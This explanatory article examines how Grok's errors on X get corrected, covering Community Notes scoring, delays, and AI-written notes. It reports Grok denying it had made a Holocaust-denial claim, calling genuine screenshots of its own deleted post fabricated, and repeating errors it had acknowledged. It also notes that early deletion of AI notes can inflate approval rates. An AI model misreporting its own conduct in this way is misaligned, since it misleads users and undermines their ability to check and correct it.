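Those 5,384 replies were posts that users had questioned, not Grok's answers to them. Applying the figure to Grok's errors is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because Grok's answers are also replies, most have tiny audiences, and X won't display a note until several people have rated it. But Grok is much better known than most accounts, and some contributors may watch it for mistakes.

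Nobody seems to have published a count of the notes on Grok's own posts, although the data exists. X publishes each note with the identifier of the post it concerns. Bobek and colleagues had the identifiers of 169,137 Grok answers, but they matched notes only to the posts that people were asking Grok about. Matching notes to the answers as well would show how often contributors write notes about Grok's errors and how often X displays them.

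Arguments with Grok don't appear to alert the people who write notes, either. After allowing for differences such as a post's topic and popularity, Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a displayed note.

Grok may even have drawn some people away from writing Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after the launch, there were fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected. Three months is a short period for establishing a trend, and other changes on X that spring could have contributed to the shortfall. If Grok did reduce participation, it is answering more questions while fewer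 people are left to write notes correcting its errors.

### An answer about Auschwitz

On 17 November 2025, a user asked Grok about the gas chambers at Auschwitz in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier. Grok replied in French that the plans of the crematoria showed facilities for disinfection. Holocaust deniers have long made this false claim (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*). Camp records and tens of thousands of witness accounts document that the Nazis built the gas chambers to murder people.

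The Auschwitz Memorial took a screenshot and drew attention to the exchange on X. It objected that the answer distorted history and broke the platform's rules, Newsday reported. The Memorial also argued with Grok in public, according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*.

The next day, Grok answered a separate question in German. It called the statement about the crematoria false, blamed a glitch, and said the post had been "immediately deleted and corrected". But French media found the post still online on Wednesday evening, two days after it appeared. More than a million people had seen it by then, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. In other answers, Grok denied ever having made the claim.

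The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X, which brought more press coverage. The post eventually disappeared, but the Memorial had preserved it, according to Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok*.

The second question did produce an admission, but in another language and another conversation. If only the median audience of 44 saw the admission, it could have corrected at most about one in 23,000 of the people who saw the error. Earlier readers learned nothing from the deletion, as with Waltz's deletion of the dinner picture. The Memorial's screenshot did more to inform people because it showed the error and the objection together, and newspapers could then report both.

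### A photograph from Gaza

The other case began with an accurate post. On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana, working for the Associated Press, photographed a girl in a crowd pleading for food in Gaza City. An X account shared the picture the next day with the right location, and the post drew more than five million views. When users asked Grok about the picture, Grok said it showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014.

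The details changed from one answer to the next. In DW's example, Grok dated the photo to 10 August 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes an answer that gave 11 August and credited the Reuters photographer Rodi Said. A Facebook post that tagged Grok gave 13 August. Someone who compared these versions would have had reason to doubt them all, but each user normally saw only one answer.

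Other users objected and added context notes. At 2:59 a.m. on 28 July, Grok posted a correct answer that named Hana, the date and the place. About 30 hours later, it again identified the girl in the picture as a Yazidi in Iraq. By then people were repeating its first answer on other platforms as evidence that the photograph was old.

Fact-checkers settled the matter by tracing the picture to the Associated Press and finding other photos from the same scene. Their articles gave readers a stable source to cite, which Grok's correction had not done. But the articles appeared several days after the error, on the fact-checkers' own websites.

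A few days later, Grok again returned to an error it had acknowledged, this time about a different photograph. An AFP photographer had pictured nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August, but Grok identified her as a Yemeni child in 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok eventually acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day. The article quotes Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, who points out that explaining an error to a chatbot doesn't change its training data.

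Unlike a person, who will usually remember conceding a point, Grok may not carry a concession into its next conversation unless its answer there happens to draw on a correction from somewhere else. The same error can therefore remain uncorrected in hundreds of other threads on X after Grok has corrected it in one.

### When the assistant disputes the evidence

Screenshots are an unreliable way to correct an error, since anyone can fake one. In July 2025, Grok wrote about Elon Musk's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The post disappeared after almost a day. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that Grok then told users that genuine screenshots of the post were fabricated. The article's author had a screen recording of the original. A user who asked Grok whether the screenshots were real got the wrong answer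 and could no longer check the thread.

Sometimes the person an error is about can correct it directly. Atlanta Black Star (2025) reported that in June 2025 Grok verified a fake comment attributed to Musk, and that Musk denied making it. Few people in that position have as large an audience as Musk does on the platform where the error appeared.

All these errors became known because someone with evidence or a following noticed them. We can't infer from them how often Grok's errors get corrected, since an error that nobody noticed would not have made the news. The cases suggest that once an error has spread, whether it gets corrected depends heavily on people and institutions outside the thread.

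### Who gets attacked for correcting others?

People who correct others online often receive insults in return, and some now ask Grok to make the correction for them. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. The corrections responded to false claims on five subjects, including vaccines and elections. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the poster, compared with none of the 50 that relied on Grok.

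The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Grok made people more polite. Users chose whether to involve Grok, and those who did may have been calmer or entered less heated threads. The Grok group also included people who only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than flatly contradicting it, regardless of who answers.

The way Caramancion selected the corrections may have widened the gap further, because each one needed at least one reply to qualify. A person who tags Grok normally gets a reply from Grok itself, but a person who writes a correction gets one only if somebody responds. If Grok's answers counted as replies, the Grok group could have included corrections that drew no reply from another person, and therefore no attack. The 72% also applies only to human corrections that received a reply.

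A lower risk of abuse could still encourage more people to question false posts, which would help at the first steps of the correction chain. But Caramancion did not assess whether Grok's answers were right, and a wrong answer can make users hostile to someone who posted the truth. Orsini and Mahieddine report that the French newspaper Libération and the lawmaker Aymeric Caron each published a genuine photograph from Gaza that Grok wrongly placed in Yemen. Users then accused Libération of manipulation and Caron of spreading disinformation.

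## Do notes attached to a post correct more than replies do?

Unlike a reply, a Community Note appears with the post wherever X displays it, including in timelines. Other people write and approve the note, so it can appear even if the AI agent that made the error never returns to its thread.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether notes change what people believe. Birdwatch was the original name of Community Notes. The researchers, who worked for Twitter, showed some users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. Nobody was shown the same correction as a reply, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people find an attached correction more convincing. The clearer advantage of a note is that more people see it than see a reply.

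That advantage depends on the note appearing. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the thread-starting posts that users had asked Grok to check, and on only 7.0% of those that Grok had judged false. If all the false posts had equal audiences and the notes had been there from the start, the notes would have reached 7% of the readers. Corrective replies under every false post would do equally well if 7% of readers saw them. The actual reach of notes could be higher, because they tend to go to popular posts, or lower, because X usually adds them after many people have seen the post. So a note probably works better than a reply on any one post, but it isn't clear that notes correct more people overall.

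### From draft to displayed note

New contributors to Community Notes start by rating other people's notes and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the eventual results. The writer classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why, and links to a source. At first, only other contributors see the note, and they rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

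X's scoring program then gives the note one of three statuses. The public sees the note on the post only if it is "Currently Rated Helpful". The other statuses are "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings", which applies when raters haven't reached a consensus.

If a simple majority decided, the larger political side could approve whatever it liked. The bridging algorithm looks for notes that people find helpful even when they usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues' version predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

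r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ reflects how readily raters overall call notes helpful, and iᵤ reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The note's score is iₙ, which measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for these other factors.

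Nobody tells the program which side a rater is on. It infers all these values from the ratings by minimising

Σ(r − r̂)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the prediction error, and the others are penalties for large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can and attributes only the remainder to the note. In the 2022 version, X displayed a note if its score was at least 0.40 and rejected it if the score was −0.08 or lower.

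Suppose raters in group A have a viewpoint of +1, raters in group B have a viewpoint of −1, everyone is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.3. Each of these two invented notes has 100 ratings:

| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from group A | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Helpful ratings from group B | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of ratings that are helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Slant, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
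| Score, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For note X, the prediction has to be 1 in group A, so 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1, and 0 in group B, so 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Solving these gives X a score of 0.2. Both groups give note Y an average of 0.8, so it has no slant and scores 0.5. The penalties lower both scores slightly without changing the result. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have displayed X and rejected Y.

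After the first run, the program drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes. It then scores everything again. X has changed the details since 2022 and publishes the current algorithm and its data so that others can check them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note now needs at least ten ratings to appear and five to be rejected.

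People who usually disagree can still agree on something false. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined, on COVID-19 and vaccines, were entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found more problems, using GPT-4.1 to check 634 health notes that raters had approved. About 11% cited sources that had little to do with the post, and another 14% didn't represent their sources faithfully. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes in the second group and agreed on what was wrong with each.

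One approved note was on a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note cited a page about heart disease in general that didn't mention the vaccines. A note like this can be correct without providing evidence against the claim, which may explain how both findings can be true. Its approval also suggests that raters don't always open the link.

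### Most notes never appear

Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% of 30,791 health notes never left "Needs More Ratings" status. In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) and two journalists at Indicator put the figure for all notes at 88% and report that it has been fairly stable for three years.

Some notes don't attract enough raters. By Miller and colleagues' count, 54% of the notes in "Needs More Ratings" in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing. Many of the other 46% probably failed because raters disagreed.

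Wack and Warren's figures by subject show the same pattern. Contributors wrote many notes on political posts, but few of those notes got support from both sides. Of the questioned posts about politics and government, 20.2% had notes written for them, but X displayed a note on only 2.7%, or about one in seven of the posts with notes. For posts about technology and AI, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%, or about one in three.

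DiResta (2026) describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* how influencers claimed that the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against Spencer Pratt. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI agents both submitted notes, but none met X's threshold for display. X could display more such notes by lowering the threshold, but the research organisation ISD warns in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) that this might reduce the trust in the system that makes people accept its notes.

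Meta's notes cover a smaller share of the claims that professionals check than X's do. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its former US fact-checking programme. Both can be true if Meta's contributors write about different posts from the ones AFP checks.

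The 20.5% is also much higher than the 3.3% for posts that users had asked Grok about. AFP chooses claims that it can investigate and that matter to many people, and its articles give note writers a source to cite. The posts users asked about include many that are true and many that few people saw.

Neither platform's note system is well suited to correcting an AI assistant that repeats the same error in hundreds of threads, because each reply would need its own note. Meta partly addresses this by asking contributors whether a note should also go on identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, according to its *Community Notes* page. That would work for a picture that many people share, but less well for Grok's answers about the Gaza photograph, which gave different dates each time. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) suggest matching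 posts by meaning instead, but warn that people would lose trust if notes appeared on posts where they didn't belong.

### When the post is true and the agent is wrong

X never displays a note that confirms a post. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts, 2,981 notes (27.3%) said the post was not misleading, and the public saw none of them. Wack and Warren traced this to X's scoring code, where both rules that can make a note public apply only to notes that call the post misleading.

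X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022 because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them but still doesn't let them earn "helpful" status, although it says it plans to. Contributors seem to find confirming notes useful when people already doubt the post. On the questioned posts, 60.6% of the ratings for confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called the post misleading.

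The rule also means that some of the 88% of notes that stay in "Needs More Ratings" could never be displayed, however many ratings they received. About a fifth of all the notes ever written on X say that the post is not misleading, and more ratings could only get those notes rejected.

Whether a note can correct an AI agent's error depends on which way the agent is wrong. If Grok calls a false post true, contributors can put a note on the post, where its readers will see it. But when Grok calls a true post false, a note would have to confirm the post, and X doesn't display notes that do that. For example, when Grok said the Gaza photograph was from Iraq, X would not have displayed a note under the original post confirming that it was from Gaza.

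Contributors can still write a note on Grok's answer, since it is misleading, but X almost never displays notes on replies. They can also write notes on other people's posts that repeat the false correction, but each post needs its own note. People who see only the original post and the replies doubting it won't see either kind of note.

This gap could affect many posts. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, it called the post true 51.4% of the time. If that share is roughly right, about half of the posts people ask about are true, and an agent's mistake on one of them would be a false correction.

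### AI agents as note writers

AI agents now write notes as well as posts that need them. Since September 2025, X has let them propose notes through a public API. An agent needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. Its first notes are a test, and human raters don't see them.

X automatically judges the 50 most recent test notes. At least 95% must have links that load, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse and harassment. A small language model also scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving opinions, and most notes must score above the lowest levels. These checks don't cover whether the note is true or whether the linked page supports it.

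An agent that passes can propose about ten notes a day at first. Its later quota depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. By Miller and colleagues' figures, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful among notes with enough ratings. That is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to about five notes a day.

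Agents find posts through feeds that X builds from users' requests for notes and from questions such as "@grok is this true?", so a question to Grok can lead to a note even if Grok answers incorrectly.

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It first predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, then has two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a picture is out of context, the source has to show that exact picture. This should catch some of the irrelevant sources that Wu and colleagues found in human notes. After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks unlikely to succeed.

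In the first months of the programme, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X displayed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. By September, its six accounts were writing 55% of displayed notes and more than 90% of all AI notes, according to DiResta's *Briefing*.

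X displayed early AI notes about twice as often as human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the think tank R Street Institute of 31,464 AI notes written up to March 2026, found that X had displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 14.1% and 9.0% between February and early May. DiResta found a rate of about 9% for X's own writers when deleted notes were included. The AI advantage may have shrunk as the agents moved on to harder posts, but the studies may also have counted deleted notes differently.

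R Street also found that, among notes that received a final verdict, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes. But a writer can raise its approval rate without writing better notes by deleting notes before raters can reject them. In Miller and colleagues' data, deletion does reduce the number of rejected notes, although it may have had less effect in the months that R Street studied.

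An agent can draft a note in minutes, but it still has to wait for people to rate it, so its speed helps less than it might seem. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict and human notes took 6.3, a difference that could be chance. Miller and colleagues also summarise an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), in which an AI writer's notes were better than the human average but came later.

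### Do human raters keep control?

Li, De and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue that people trust notes because of who approves them, not who writes them. On this view, machines can write any number of notes and people will still decide what the public sees, as long as only people rate them. Figures from June support part of this argument. X's own system, the Community Writer, produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted roughly 40,000 notes. Human raters rejected or passed over the great majority of those, and about 3,600 appeared.

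But raters can approve only the notes they are shown, and the Community Writer picks its posts partly by how likely raters are to approve a note. This steers it away from false claims that divide people. Its models also learn from what raters have found helpful, and Li, De and colleagues themselves warn that a writer trained this way might become good at writing persuasive but inaccurate notes. If raters often fail to check sources, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest, their approval is a weak defence against such notes.

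There is little sign yet that machine-written notes are exhausting the volunteers who rate them. R Street calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers. Based on the shares Miller and colleagues report, the Community Writer used about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as everyone else. The proportion of notes that never get a verdict has also stayed about the same.

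Part of that efficiency comes from avoiding arguments, since contested notes attract many ratings and still don't appear. Early deletion also saves ratings, but the Community Writer can delete a note after as few as three ratings. If the first three raters dislike an accurate note, people with other views may never get to rate it.

Human writers may be losing interest in writing notes. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the agents arrived. Miller and colleagues describe the agents' work as an addition to what people write, noting that no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note. But people might have written notes on some of those posts if the agents hadn't, because a person who finds a good note already there has no reason to write another.

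X's Community Writer seems to have replaced some notes that others would have written. If X displayed 186 notes for every 100 a year earlier, and the Community Writer wrote 55% of them, everyone else wrote about 84, a drop of about a sixth. The periods don't match exactly, and people may have stopped writing notes for other reasons, such as being able to ask Grok instead.

The dispute over who runs the agents sharpened in October 2026. Earlier that year, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes* had described power over notes as passing to a few hobbyists and researchers, but Miller and colleagues' paper and the code released with it then showed that X ran the bots behind most of the published notes. Raters could see that a note was AI-generated, but apparently not that it came from X.

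Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses only the public interface, has the same quotas as other AI writers, and is open source. But DiResta's objection is about cost. The Community Writer makes about 66 drafts for every note that appears. X's engineers get access to Grok and to posts on X for free, while an outsider would have to pay for the same access. So even if the rules are equal, only X can afford to write on this scale.

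For correcting AI errors, a note writer's independence from the model being corrected matters more than fairness between competitors. Grok answers questions in threads, and versions of Grok draft most of the notes that X displays. If the model misidentifies a genuine photograph as old, it may give the wrong answer in the thread and then repeat it in a proposed note. The mistake might still be caught, because the drafting system does more research and checking than a quick reply involves, and people have to approve the note. But a writer built on a different model would be less likely to make the same mistake.

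### Who corrects a wrong note?

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong reply because everyone who sees the post sees the note. Wack and Warren's data give a rough idea of how often notes could be wrong. X had displayed notes on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true, and over a third of those notes only added context or disputed a detail. So a note contradicted the main claim on at most about 1% of these posts, and in those cases either Grok or the note was wrong.

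X relies mainly on further ratings to remove a wrong note. If enough contributors with different views mark a displayed note as unhelpful, its score falls and it disappears. Contributors can also write a note arguing that the post is not misleading, but only other raters will see it, so the public sees the wrong note without a rebuttal until it disappears.

The same remedy can remove a good note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that disputed a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and earned "helpful" status within about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but the bridging algorithm evidently didn't keep the note up.

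In February 2026, X introduced "collaborative notes", in which Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes a new version if the suggestions seem worth including. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to accept factual corrections and added context, and notes improved most when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. Grok receives these challenges and corrects its text because the system passes them to it.

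Few readers saw the collaborative notes, since only 1.8% of them reached "helpful" status. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of participation. They also found that most of these notes were on posts with no other notes. Such posts may have been harder to write about or less widely seen.

Meta doesn't let anyone edit a submitted note, though its writer can delete it. The author of the post can ask for another review, and the note stays up while different contributors decide whether to remove it. New ratings can also make the note disappear and reappear for the first two weeks, and then Meta locks its status. Meta notifies some people who commented on or reposted a post before it got a note, but its rules include no similar message for people who read a note that contributors later reject.

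## Does the correction arrive while people are still looking?

A note on X typically appears 15 to 21 hours after the post it corrects, and by then most people who will share the post have already shared it. The note can still inform anyone who sees the post later, but earlier viewers learn about it only if they return to the post or the platform notifies them.

### A formula for correction reach

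When a correction appears, the share of people exposed to the error who also see the correction is

R = F·n + (1 − F)·v

F is the share of views that came before the correction, n is the chance that an earlier viewer gets a notification and looks at the correction, and v is the chance that a later viewer sees it. All the inputs in this table are invented:

| Correction | F | n | v | Correction reach, R |
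|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply far down the thread | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Attached note | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Attached note, with half the earlier viewers notified | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 58% |
| Attached note that appears sooner | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 54% |

The attached note reaches 18 times as many people as the reply, but it still misses most people who saw the error. Making the note impossible to overlook (v = 1) would add only two points to its reach. Notifying earlier viewers or displaying the note sooner would help far more.

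These figures assume that a correction appears, so R has to be multiplied by the chance that one does. Wack and Warren found that corrections appeared on 7.0% of the posts Grok had judged false. At that rate, the first attached note in the table would reach 1.3% of the people who saw false posts, hardly more than a buried reply would reach if every false post had one.

Sometimes no note appears even when many people write one. According to Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* (2026), dozens of people wrote notes on one false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral vote, but raters couldn't agree on any of them.

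The formula counts each view as a separate person, although some people see a post both before and after its correction. It also leaves out people who never see the error because the correction slowed its spread, and it doesn't measure whether anyone believes the correction.

### How long notes take

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski et al., 2026) examined 237,180 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi et al., 2025) measured delays over a later period. Two studies of narrower groups of posts found similar delays.

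| Study | Posts | Median time to first note | Median time to displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | English posts, October 2022 to June 2024 | not given | 18.1 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Posts with notes from January 2023 to May 2025 | not given | 15.3 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | English health posts, up to August 2025 | 10.4 hours | 17.6 hours, to any verdict |
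| Bobek and colleagues | Posts that users asked Grok about, March to May 2025 | 10 hours | 21 hours |

Wu and colleagues get a total wait of 17.6 hours by adding the median wait for a first note to the median wait for a verdict, which is 7.2 hours. The total is approximate because the sum of two medians generally isn't the median of the combined wait. The verdict may also be that the note is unhelpful.

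The averages are much longer than the medians because some notes take days or weeks. Half of the displayed notes appeared within 15.3 hours. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues concluded from an average of 65.7 hours that notes are about as slow as professional fact-checks, which can take up to four days. That comparison makes a typical note look slower than it is.

Much of the wait comes before anyone has written a note. In the health data, a quarter of posts had a first note within 3.4 hours, but for a tenth, the first note took more than 49 hours. Bobek and colleagues found that even the first request for a note came a median of 7.5 hours after the post. Users had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually had a note displayed, so a wrong answer from Grok can stay up for many hours before a note contradicts it.

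AI note writers can shorten only the time before a note is written. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes rated helpful took a median of 6.2 hours after being written to earn that rating. In the data for Chuai and colleagues' 2026 paper, posts with displayed notes took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. Even if an AI agent wrote a note the moment a post appeared, about half of those reposts would typically come before anyone outside the programme could see the note.

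Late notes are also less likely to be displayed, and those that are displayed take longer to appear. This may be because fewer raters look at old posts, or because posts that nobody corrects quickly are harder to check.

False claims often come in bursts, which makes the delay worse. Wu and colleagues found that health posts with proposed notes surged around outbreaks, vaccine decisions and policy disputes. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that it is hard for notes to keep up with fast-moving events such as natural disasters and political violence.

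### The same problem before Community Notes

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) found a similar lag years before X showed the public its first note. In *Hoaxy*, they tracked tweets that shared false news and tweets that shared fact-checks. Overall, the fact-checks lagged by 10 to 20 hours. A few very active accounts shared much of the false news, while the sharing of fact-checks was more spread out among ordinary users.

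On Facebook, fact-checks often reached a rumour without stopping it. In *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) tracked thousands of rumours through comments linking to Snopes, a fact-checking website. People who had reshared a rumour were more likely to delete it after receiving such a comment. But large cascades, or chains of reshares from a single post, collected hundreds of Snopes comments and kept spreading.

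A comment under one person's copy of a rumour does little for people who see another copy. Users also copied rumours into new posts, and Friggeri and colleagues found that the wording changed over time and that different versions dominated different bursts of sharing. Meta's notes partly solve this because they also appear on reshares of the original post, but a reworded copy can still appear without a note.

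Corrections may also have to compete with claims that spread faster. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2017), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, found that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to form a chain of ten retweets.

These studies compared true news stories with false ones, not false stories with their corrections, so they don't show that a correction spreads six times more slowly than the error it corrects. A later analysis of the same data found that false stories had larger cascades, but that the differences in shape disappeared among cascades of the same size.

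When a note is attached to a post, each new repost also spreads the correction, so the note doesn't have to outpace the error. It does have to appear before people stop reposting.

### What a note does once it appears

The most detailed evidence on what happens next comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. From 16 March to 23 June 2023, they monitored the Community Notes website and found 40,078 posts with proposed notes. They recorded each post's views, replies, likes and reposts every five minutes for three weeks. X displayed notes on 6,757 of these posts.

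The researchers then estimated how each noted post would have done without its note by building a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. They chose the weights so the average closely followed the noted post on every measure until the note appeared. If the noted post then fell behind its synthetic control, they attributed the gap to the note.

| Measure, 48 hours after the note appeared | Estimated average without a note | Average with a note | Change in growth after the note | Change in total |
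|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Notes nearly halved the reposts that came after them, but reduced total reposts by only about an eighth because most had already happened. In X's own earlier randomised test, notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. The drop in later reposts is larger than the effect on individual users, which makes sense because each repost a note prevents would have shown the post to more people, some of whom would have reposted it too.

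The table also gives a rough value for F. If the 160,000 views avoided were 13.5% of the growth expected without a note, that expected growth was about 1.18 million views, and about 1.02 million views still came after the note. The other 1.71 million, or 63% of the 2.73 million views the posts actually had, came before it. The same calculation puts about 85% of reposts before the note, so measuring delay by reposts alone makes notes seem to reach readers later than they do.

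With F at 0.63 and the invented v of 0.9, an attached note would reach 33% of viewers rather than 18%. But the 0.63 is an average that depends heavily on a few posts with enormous audiences, so F could be different for a typical post.

For every view a note prevented, about six later views included the note. Notes therefore seem to do more by informing people who see a false post than by reducing how many people see it.

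Notes also changed the shape of cascades. The longest chain of reposts fell from an estimated 16.6 to 15.9 on average, and the largest number of reposts at any one depth fell from 1,571 to 1,388. Structural virality, the average distance between two accounts in the cascade, fell from 6.19 to 5.95.

Smaller cascades tend to be shallower anyway, so Slaughter and colleagues also compared cascades that had grown by the same amount after the note. Those with notes were still shallower and less viral, though no narrower. This suggests that notes discourage reposting more among people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than among those who get it directly from its author. The author's followers may be more likely to trust the post despite the note.

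### How the effect shrinks with delay

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes prevented the most reposts when they appeared soon after the post. The fastest quarter of notes appeared within 12 hours. A late note has fewer reposts left to prevent, so it would prevent fewer even if it discouraged each reader as much as an early one.

Late notes also seem to do less to discourage reposting. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, found that notes reduced later reposts by 68.0% when they appeared four to eight hours after the post, but by 46.1% when they appeared after 20 to 24 hours. People who share a day-old post may be more committed to it, but posts that get late notes may also differ from those that get early ones.

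In the 2026 version, the reduction averaged 61.2% from one to 12 hours after the note appeared. It grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. But total reposts over the first 36 hours fell by only 14.9%. The researchers estimated that displaying every note two hours after its post would have reduced the total by 52.3%, while displaying notes after more than 24 hours would not have reduced it by a statistically significant amount.

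The two-hour estimate assumes that notes would work as well if they appeared much earlier than most do now. X would have to find enough raters in those two hours, and faster notes might contain more mistakes.

Both studies compared posts whose notes were displayed with posts whose notes never were. The two groups could differ in ways that their earlier activity doesn't reveal. For example, news coverage exposing a false claim might both help a note win approval and make people stop sharing the post. Slaughter and colleagues tested their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. This makes it less likely that the decline began before the note appeared, but it doesn't rule out another cause that arose at the same time as the note.

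The studies also seem to disagree about pictures and videos. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes were associated with larger reductions in engagement when posts had media, especially when the note writer suspected that someone had altered it. Chuai and colleagues found that notes worked less well on posts with media. Posts with pictures may attract more reposts, so a note could prevent more reposts on them even if it reduced reposts by a smaller percentage.

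### Why one study found no effect

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no evidence that the launch of public notes reduced retweets or likes of misleading posts. They compared engagement before and after two dates in 2022. On 6 October, notes became visible to everyone in the United States, and on 11 December, X extended the programme to the rest of the world.

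This comparison measured the effect of the whole programme, including posts whose notes were never displayed. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, X displayed notes on 16.9% of the posts, and the notes reduced those posts' total reposts by 11.6%. If those figures were typical, the average reduction across all the posts would have been about 2%, which is hard to detect when repost counts range from a few to many thousands.

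The launch study also covered months when notes were less effective. Its data ended in April 2023, about six months after the first launch. In the 2024 paper, notes reduced later reposts by only about 25% in each of the programme's first two months, but by 70.5% after 21 months.

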